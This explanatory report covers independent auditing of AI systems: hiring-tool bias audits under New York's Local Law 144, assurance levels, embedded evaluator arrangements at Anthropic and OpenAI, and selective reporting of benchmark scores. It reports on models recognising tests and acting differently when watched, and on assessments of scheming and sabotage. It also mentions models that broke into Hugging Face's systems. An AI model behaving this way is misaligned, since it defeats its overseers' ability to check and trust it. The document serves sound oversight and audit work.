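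The absence of third-party work on labour is harder to dismiss. Outsiders can test a model for bias by asking it questions, but they can't find out what its data labellers earned unless the developer tells them. Developers' reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, which suggests that they were able to report these costs but chose to stop. One interviewee called the environment "a touchy subject".

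The study looked only at models, so it cannot show whether anyone examines the systems built from them. To find audits of those systems, Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents. They found 58 that dealt with how an AI system's parts fit together, how the system fits its surroundings, or how several AI systems interact.

Even in this selected group, 69% of documents assessed technical performance, 45% lack of bias, 21% security and 19% privacy. Only 7% assessed oversight, meaning whether it is clear who has the authority to make decisions and whether those people exercise it. Oversight is the quality closest to the hospital's worry about over-reliance. One of the few examples examined whether social workers kept or changed their own risk scores after seeing those of a child-protection algorithm, and an auditor could run a similar test on the hospital's nurses.

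Nearly two-thirds of the 58 documents proposed an audit method rather than applying an existing one, so the percentages describe what researchers think audits should cover more than what audits do cover. The search ended in November 2024 and relied mainly on academic databases. Commercial audits since then may cover different harms, but their reports are often private.

### New York City's Local Law 144

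New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, specifies what auditors of hiring tools must examine. Since July 2023, employers have needed a recent "bias audit" before using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool falls under the law if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. The employer must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

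The audit is a simple calculation, which *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The auditor divides each rate by the highest one, which gives women an "impact ratio" of 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

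Auditors must calculate these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. They do not have to examine age, disability or pregnancy, all long-standing grounds for discrimination in hiring. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research by Lara Groves and colleagues, which found that industry lobbying helped to keep these characteristics out. Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, so ratios for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants are often missing.

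Coverage is limited even for race and sex. An impact ratio compares how often a tool selects people from each group, but it doesn't measure whether the tool selects the right people. A tool that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 for every large group. Gerchick and colleagues found an audit that used a random-number function to generate the applicants' scores, so it did not test the tool at all.

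For tools that score applicants, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. But an employer might interview only the top tenth, where the difference between groups could be much larger. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company could publish an audit containing little or no data about its own applicants. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that auditors may exclude some historical data, such as particular periods, as long as they disclose the choice in the audit.

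Missing data on applicants' race or sex makes the ratios even less certain. Suppose 20 more people had applied in the example above without stating their sex. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, the selection rate for women would be 40 out of 120 and the impact ratio would fall to 0.67. If they were all women whom the tool advanced, the ratio would rise to 1. Gerchick and colleagues applied this reasoning to the published audits, 83% of which lacked the race or sex of some applicants. They calculated that 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8.

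That assumption is deliberately extreme, since the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to one group. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. Under either assumption, the published ratios are less precise than they look. Some auditors and vendors still drew confident conclusions from them. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though most applicants' demographic data was missing, and the researchers found no case of that auditor failing a tool.

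### Compliance and enforcement in New York

Few employers have published audits. An early study by Lucas Wright and colleagues found 13 audit reports. Gerchick and colleagues searched from July 2023 to early November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 separate audits. They located audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest US firms by revenue, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies used software to track applicants.

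The other companies may not have broken the law. Many may not use the software in a way that the law covers, and each employer decides this for itself. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The department had reviewed 32 published audits and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had neither used its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. It relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls the comptroller's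 staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department.

The department accepted most of the recommendations and promised staff training, written procedures and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects the department to toughen enforcement generally under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. Better enforcement should produce more audits and fewer mistakes in them, but it would not help a 58-year-old whom a tool rejects because of her age, since an auditor can comply fully with Local Law 144 without checking for age discrimination.

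### Whether wide audits become shallow

Auditors can't simply test more, because their time and money are limited. Suppose the hospital's auditor can run 3,000 test conversations. Spreading them evenly over 24 cells gives 125 per cell. By the same arithmetic as for the dosage criterion, a perfect score in a cell would rule out only failure rates above about 2.4%. Testing only the six heaviest cells would allow 500 conversations in each and lower that limit to 0.6%. An audit of all 24 cells could therefore reassure the hospital while establishing very little about the harms most likely to kill someone.

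France's institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, addresses this problem in advice summarised in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). INESIA recommends that evaluators first establish what decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. They should then start with light tests to see where deeper ones are worthwhile, and report the limitations clearly.

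The hospital might be deciding whether to let the chatbot rate patients with limited English. The auditor could hold 50 conversations for each of the 24 cells, using 1,200 of the 3,000, and spend the other 1,800 where problems appear. This works well for common failures. If the chatbot fails in 5% of conversations, 50 attempts have a 92% chance of revealing at least one failure. If it fails in 1%, the chance is only about 40%. Light tests are a poor way to rule out rare but deadly omissions, so the auditor should test for those in depth from the start.

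Under INESIA's advice, some cells will get little or no attention, which is acceptable only if readers know which ones. An auditor should list the harms, groups and stages that the audit did not test and give the reason, such as lack of access, money or a reliable method. Davis and colleagues cite an audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics that examined a single product because the auditors lacked access to others. The auditors considered it as important to establish what they were not auditing as what they were.

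A list like this could become an excuse for testing very little, and it cannot include harms that nobody has thought of, but it would still have helped in New York. Local Law 144 requires auditors to state how many applicants they left out because their race or sex was unknown, but not to state that nobody tested for discrimination by age, disability or pregnancy. A job applicant who sees the words "bias audit" could easily assume that the audit covered these too.

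## What auditors can see, and how much confidence that supports

How firmly an auditor can state a conclusion depends partly on what the developer lets the auditor see. For example, an outsider with an ordinary account can find out how often a company's health assistant recommends an overdose. To find out whether the company tested the assistant before release, the auditor needs the company's records, and preferably a conversation with the people who ran the tests.

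### Four levels of access

The examples in this table concern the health assistant and the general-purpose model underneath it.

| What the auditor can use | A claim this can support | A claim this cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The assistant now on sale stays within the overdose limit | The underlying model could not help someone make a nerve agent, since a filter may be hiding what it knows |
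| Deeper access to the model | Even with its filters off, the model gave no working instructions under the best prompts the auditor could devise | The company's own staff use the model only with the filters on |
| Internal documents | According to its records, the company ran every test that its release policy requires | The records are complete, and staff follow the policy when a deadline is close |
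| Staff and live systems | The release that the auditor watched went through all the required checks | No other team is training a model out of the auditor's sight |

Developers may give evaluators deeper access to a model by letting them read its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers, or test a version without safeguards. Evaluators who have the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, can also study its internal activity or retrain it to see whether it can do the tasks it refuses. Auditors call access black-box if they can only send prompts and read outputs, grey-box if they can also see some of the model's internals, and white-box if they have full access.

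Outsiders have had some of this access for years. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early checkpoints (versions of a model saved before release) since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of strategic deception and sabotage in GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, that compared the model with pre-release checkpoints. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave more access, sharing both their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and non-public information about their own use of AI.

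Internal documents can lead an auditor to disagree with the company. METR read a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and other non-public data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

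The case for letting evaluators work among a developer's staff is that documents and copies of systems go out of date. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that developers constantly change their models' tools and permissions, so a replica built for remote evaluators may soon stop matching the system in use. Evaluators on site can also compare what they were told with what they see, which makes omissions easier to spot.

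### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants distinguish two grades of confidence. In a reasonable assurance engagement under ISAE 3000, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion positively, for example that in their opinion the assistant met the dosage criterion. A limited assurance engagement involves less work and leaves a higher risk, although the result must still be meaningful to its readers. The practitioner words this conclusion negatively, stating that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the assistant failed.

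The negative wording can sound more reassuring than it should. For limited assurance, an auditor might ask how the company ran its own dosage tests, look for inconsistencies in the results and test the assistant with 300 new questions. An assistant that recommended overdoses five times as often as the criterion allows would have a 22% chance of answering all 300 without recommending an overdose. With 3,000 questions, that chance would be less than one in a million.

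Neither grade amounts to certainty, and a company determined to deceive can mislead auditors at either one. For example, it could give the auditor a more careful model than the one it sells, and then even 3,000 clean answers would not show how the sold model behaves.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that auditors look mainly for mistakes and carelessness at the lower levels, and also try to rule out deception by the company at the higher ones.

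| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors check | Deception it could withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with chains of thought and the option to switch off some filters; a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Almost none, because auditors take most company statements at face value |
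| AAL-2 (moderate) | Several months or more | Some model internals; safety documents, incident records and samples of logs; interviews across the company | Whether a sample of the company's own tests can be repeated; whether staff follow policy; whether customers get the model the auditors tested | Cherry-picked test results, but not sophisticated fraud or secret training runs |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to every model; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Major decisions as they happen; what the company does with its computing power | Most concealment, but not sabotage of the auditors' monitoring tools or collusion among several parties |
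| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; inspections of buildings at short notice; several independently chosen audit teams | All the above, plus the hardware and the verification tools themselves | Determined cheating by a well-funded company, except by wholly new methods |

A high level means that the auditor is confident in the conclusion, even if it is unfavorable to the company. For example, an AAL-3 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards are terrible.

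The label "limited assurance" may also mislead readers who know the term from accounting. Brundage and colleagues admit that the work at AAL-1 would not qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards, so an accountant might refuse to give even limited assurance, in the ISAE 3000 sense, based on an AAL-1 engagement.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies, which might include, for example, any company that in the previous year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They do not yet recommend AAL-3 or AAL-4 for anyone, although they think governments might eventually need AAL-4 to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

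Cost is one reason not to require the highest level everywhere. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 engagement might cost $300,000–$600,000, an AAL-2 engagement $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

### When more access helps

The scheme's assumption that deeper access generally supports more confidence is sensible, but whether it holds depends on the claim. An ordinary account is best for testing the dosage criterion because it shows the auditor what customers get. Testing the model without its filters would give the auditor a lot of information, but about a product that customers can't buy.

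An auditor can also make what Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error" by treating part of a company as if it represented the whole. They describe four ways this happens. The auditor may examine the best-behaved of many models. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the audit. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together. Or the company may protect its public interface well but store its weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without safeguards. An auditor with white-box access to a single model could make all four mistakes, so the higher AALs require a wider view of the company as well as a closer look at its models.

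Auditors who are allowed into a company's offices may still be unable to access its models. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The investigators could ask staff how OpenAI had assembled the data and request more transcripts. But according to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they delegated a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

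Sometimes the evidence is ambiguous even for insiders. METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It examined performance data, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

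METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it as well. Giving an outsider the same access as employees would therefore not by itself settle questions the employees are unsure about. Commenting on METR's access to Anthropic, Irene Solaiman, now Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

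### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to criminals, so it wants outsiders to examine the material and publish their own reasoned conclusions.

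Anthropic gives METR unusually generous access. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. It compares the arrangement to regulators stationing resident examiners inside the largest banks.

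METR's broad scope covers Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

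The comparison with bank examiners fits METR's access to Anthropic but overstates its authority. A bank cannot ask its examiners to leave because they have a legal right to be there, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic:

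| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results and conversations with researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software |
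| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model learns from rewards) | Samples of checkpoints and of the model's behaviour in that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, with raw chains of thought; selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |

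Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December. Transluce may ask for more access during the project, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

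OpenAI's publication terms are more restrictive than Anthropic's. Transluce controls its own report, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, at least one of which it will see. Transluce's full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, a much wider category than Anthropic's list. Transluce can say whether these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

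Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo says it also cannot publish information based on employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

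Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety check. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in a log. Otherwise, it would need OpenAI to attest to the claim. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report only the refusal and how it limited the conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since people misremember things and a formal statement is harder to disown than a casual remark. But it also means that what an auditor learns in an interview, which should help check the company's account, can sometimes be published only as another statement by the company.

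Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors but argues that they fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce's announcement supports him by describing its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, so the November terms may be a step towards the original promise.

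One advantage of OpenAI's approach is that four organisations with different methods are less likely to share a blind spot than six people from one organisation. But none of the four sees the whole company, so they could all miss a problem outside their tasks.

### How far off the top levels are

None of these arrangements reaches AAL-3. METR's access to Anthropic comes closest because it is broad and meant to continue. But AAL-3 calls for several accredited auditors and the authority to examine anything, whereas METR has roughly the access of one internal team. Transluce's pilot has the short duration of AAL-1 but includes safety documents and transcripts that Brundage and colleagues would expect at AAL-2, so it does not fit neatly into any level.

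Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. They regard periodic reviews as a stopgap. By that standard, OpenAI's six-week and four-month pilots are only a beginning. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

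The top levels also need technology that is not ready. To rule out a secret training run, auditors would have to account for the company's computing power without relying on the company's word. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools, has worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on evaluations inside secure enclaves, hardware that lets the developer and the evaluator each keep their information private. As of January 2026, they had tried this only on small systems not in commercial use. At that time, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They suggested that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

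### Models that recognise tests

The AALs mainly concern deception by the company. Hardware checks can prove that the auditor tested the right model, but even a perfect AAL-4 audit could not prove that the model behaved as it would have outside a test. The company may know no more about this than the auditor does.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished model is not enough. One is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In the GPT-5.5 experiment described earlier, the model often suspected a test but still answered correctly, so suspicion does not always change behaviour. But Apollo says its joint work with OpenAI has shown that awareness of evaluation and oversight does affect how models act.

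Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of them. An auditor runs 3,000 tests and sees no bad behaviour. Only 300 of those tests show how the model normally acts, so the auditor can rule out failure rates above about 1%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 clean results would usually support. The auditor also wouldn't know that the model recognised 90% of the tests. If it recognised all of them, running more would not help.

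Access makes the problem easier to study. Evaluators who can read a model's chains of thought can count how often the text mentions that the model may be in a test. Those who can see records of real use can check how it behaves outside tests. Apollo plans to do something similar at OpenAI by looking for attempted subversion in training, evaluations and the company's everyday use of its models.

Each method has a limitation. A model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Records of everyday use contain few of the situations that worry evaluators most, such as an opportunity to disable a safeguard unseen. If evaluators create such a situation, they are again running a test. Apollo will therefore also examine whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. If not, finding no trace of subversion in thousands of transcripts would be much weaker evidence that none occurred.

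## How evidence gets left out of an audit

An auditor with excellent access can still publish a misleading report, because evidence can go missing at any point between the developer's tests and the reader. An omission is material if the missing evidence could change a reasonable reader's conclusion. Leaving out where the pharmacists worked would not change a reader's conclusion about the health assistant, but leaving out a second test in which it recommended 40 overdoses could lead a pharmacy chain to buy a product it would otherwise have rejected. The omission is material whether an employee forgot the file or hid it, because the reader lacks the same evidence either way.

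### Where evidence goes missing

| Omission | Example | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Never tested | Nobody asks the assistant about children's doses | The list of tests has no entry for children |
| Tested but unreported | The company tests drug interactions, gets bad results and doesn't mention the test | Pharmacists' invoices, computing bills, leftover files |
| Reported selectively | The company tests ten versions and publishes only the highest score | The score falls when somebody repeats the test on new questions |
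| Misdescribed | The company counts unanswered questions as correct answers | The totals don't match the raw data |
| Withheld from the auditor | The company keeps back its file of customer complaints | Other documents refer to the file, or the auditor has a record of asking for it |
| Withheld from the reader | The auditor reads the complaints, but the company removes them from the public report | A visible redaction, or nothing at all if the auditor may not mention it |

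An outsider can identify tests that nobody ran by comparing the published list of tests with the harms that matter, as the section on coverage did for New York's hiring audits. Finding the other omissions usually requires records from inside the company. For example, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR called this a significant issue but still agreed with the report's overall conclusion because of other evidence. Whether an error is material therefore depends partly on how strong the other evidence for the conclusion is.

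### How much the best score exaggerates

Selective reporting is hard to spot because every published number can be true. Suppose a company has ten versions of its health assistant, and each would answer 80% of questions correctly in the long run. The company tests each version on a separate random sample of 400 questions. The scores will vary by chance around 80%, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. The company then publishes the highest score without disclosing the other nine.

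A single score has about a 93.3% chance of being less than 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. The highest of ten scores is below that threshold only if all ten are, and the chance of that is 0.933 to the tenth power, or about 50%. So about half the time, the highest score is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the true value.

In general, if Φ(z) is the chance that one score is less than z standard deviations above the truth, the chance for the best of N scores is Φ(z) to the power N. Averaging over that distribution gives the expected inflation:

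| Versions tested | Expected inflation, in standard deviations | Average published score (true score 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 81.7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 83.1% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 84% |

Inflation grows slowly with the number of versions, and even 100 versions would add only about 2.5 standard deviations. The size of the test often matters more. With 100 questions instead of 400, the standard deviation doubles to 4 points, and the best of 27 versions would score about 88%.

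These figures apply when the versions are equally good and their errors are independent. If the true scores also varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 27 would score about 85.7% on average, but half of its lead over the average version would be real, so it would score about 82.8% on new questions. The inflation would also be smaller if all the versions answered the same 400 questions, because an unusually easy set would raise every score together.

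A developer ought to choose the best version, but it should not advertise that version with the same score that was used to choose it, because the selection inflates that score. If the developer tests the chosen version again on new questions and publishes the result whatever it is, the inflation disappears.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where anyone can enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the organisers had let a few companies test many versions privately and choose which scores to make public. Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month before the release of Llama 4.

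If those 27 versions had been equally good, publishing only the best score would have inflated it by about two standard deviations. But Meta's versions probably differed in quality, so some of the winner's advantage would have been real. Users also keep voting after a model's release, which gradually reduces the effect of early luck. This corrects the score only if the company releases the version it tested, and Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the model on the leaderboard matched the one customers could use.

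The researchers also found that the organisers' official list of retired models was incomplete. It had 47 entries, but 205 models had stopped appearing in the contests without an announcement. Nearly two-thirds of the 205 were open-weight or fully open-source models, which anyone can download.

They also found that unequal access to the Arena's data can give some developers an advantage in training. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Publishing every private score would not correct for this advantage, because the model really would be better at the test, though not necessarily at anything else.

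Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and explain that they began investigating after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few contests. When they asked about it in November 2024, they learned of the private testing. The following month, the organisers published a policy that promised to show models at a consistent rate, but the researchers still saw differences.

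The organisers disputed the paper when it came out. They said it contained factual errors, that other developers were free to submit more models, and that it made no sense to publish scores for unreleased models that outsiders could not try. They were more receptive to changing how often each model appears. Their objection to publishing those scores is reasonable for a ranking, but it doesn't justify hiding the number of attempts. A note that a company had tested 27 versions and chosen this one would let readers discount the score without learning anything about the other 26.

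### Tools that expose omissions

A plan registered in advance lists which tests will run, how many times, and what counts as a pass. It is dated and kept where the company can't alter it. If the plan lists a test of drug interactions and the report doesn't mention one, any reader can ask what happened to it. A company that wants to keep its plan secret at first can publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code computed from the text. When the company later releases the plan, readers can recompute the code and confirm that nobody has changed the text.

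Registration doesn't prevent a company from testing privately first and registering only the tests it expects to pass. It also doesn't help with harms that nobody thought to test for. Auditors sometimes have good reasons to depart from a plan, such as to follow up an alarming answer, so a report should label unplanned tests rather than leave them out.

A log of every run would reveal the private test runs. Software automatically records each test's model version, settings, time and result, and the auditor receives a copy as the work proceeds, so later deletions are obvious. The auditor would then know that a published score was the best of 27 and could insist on a retest. Singh and colleagues similarly recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every submitted result and limit the number of private versions, for example to three per provider at a time. However, someone can still run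 a test on a computer the log doesn't cover. An auditor can look for missing runs in the computing bills, but a test of 400 questions costs so little that it may not stand out.

The third tool is a table that links each claim to its evidence. For the claim that version 4.1 stays within the overdose limit, the entry might name the run, the 3,000 questions and the two pharmacists who graded the answers. Claims without evidence are then easy to spot, and a checker who opens the evidence can find errors such as the miscounted survey answer. But a developer could fill the table with favourable evidence and leave out the rest. A column for evidence against each claim would help, because a developer who left it blank would at least be claiming that none exists.

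Reporting templates tell developers and auditors which details to include. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a checklist for reports on whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Reviewers give each item one point if the report satisfies it, half a point if it partly does, and zero otherwise. The total is useful for comparing reports, but a report can score well and still lack the most important detail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the checklist to three developers' reports from spring 2025. The reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison measures what developers disclosed without it, not whether they follow it now.

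*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a checklist for reporting the circumstances of an audit, including who the auditors were and what they could access. It describes current reporting as incomplete and inconsistent, and most of the reports it covers left out details such as the auditors' conflicts of interest. An audit card would have shown readers that an auditor never received the complaints file. Neither template can reveal a false answer, though. The form will look complete even if a company tests 27 versions and writes "1" as the number of attempts.

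### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published the 11-week study described earlier, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Readers could see the conclusion but not most of the evidence behind it.

METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models themselves, as Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

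Most of the team supported the central estimate of a twofold speed-up on well-specified tasks, measured against Anthropic's pace between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The one-line summary of ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) gives the twofold figure but leaves out the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks, even though METR had published both.

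The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and assumptions about task difficulty, which is why METR's alternative analyses span a wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9.

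Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that argument much harder to sustain. An auditor limited to public models would have missed this important evidence even if no one had hidden a test result.

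Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. The analysis of Anthropic's models alone may have understated how well the earlier models performed, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase and other factors 0.2. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but called the 80% figure substantially uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR sensibly gave these answers little weight, because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster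 may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

The estimate matters because it is so close to a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. The policy counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" when capabilities advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told investors that it might imminently meet this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has, although she did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. With an estimate of 1.9 and a threshold of 2, even modest extra evidence could change a reader's mind.

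### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader category than those it announced for METR's work in October. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and to say when they depended on redacted material. METR reports that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions.

In its report, METR includes a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The table is a limited version of the one linking claims to evidence, because readers can see which kinds of evidence are missing but not what that evidence showed.

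METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Readers know the check was dropped only because METR had a plan and disclosed the change. Otherwise, they could easily have assumed that nobody had thought to check.

The redactions make disagreements about the public findings harder to settle. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them, and some of the progress comes from that extra power. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli is concerned with compute for research experiments. He illustrates his argument with a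 simple model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, though he says his main result doesn't depend on that exact equation. The redacted evidence on bottlenecks would probably help show how far compute limits research at Anthropic, but without it outsiders can only compare plausible models.

### Confidentiality against checkability

Anthropic says the redactions protect confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Even people who care only about safety have some reason to accept the redactions, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help every competitor speed up its own. Anthropic also let METR publish an uncomfortable conclusion, so there is little sign that it used the redactions to look better. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the report could not have been released without them.

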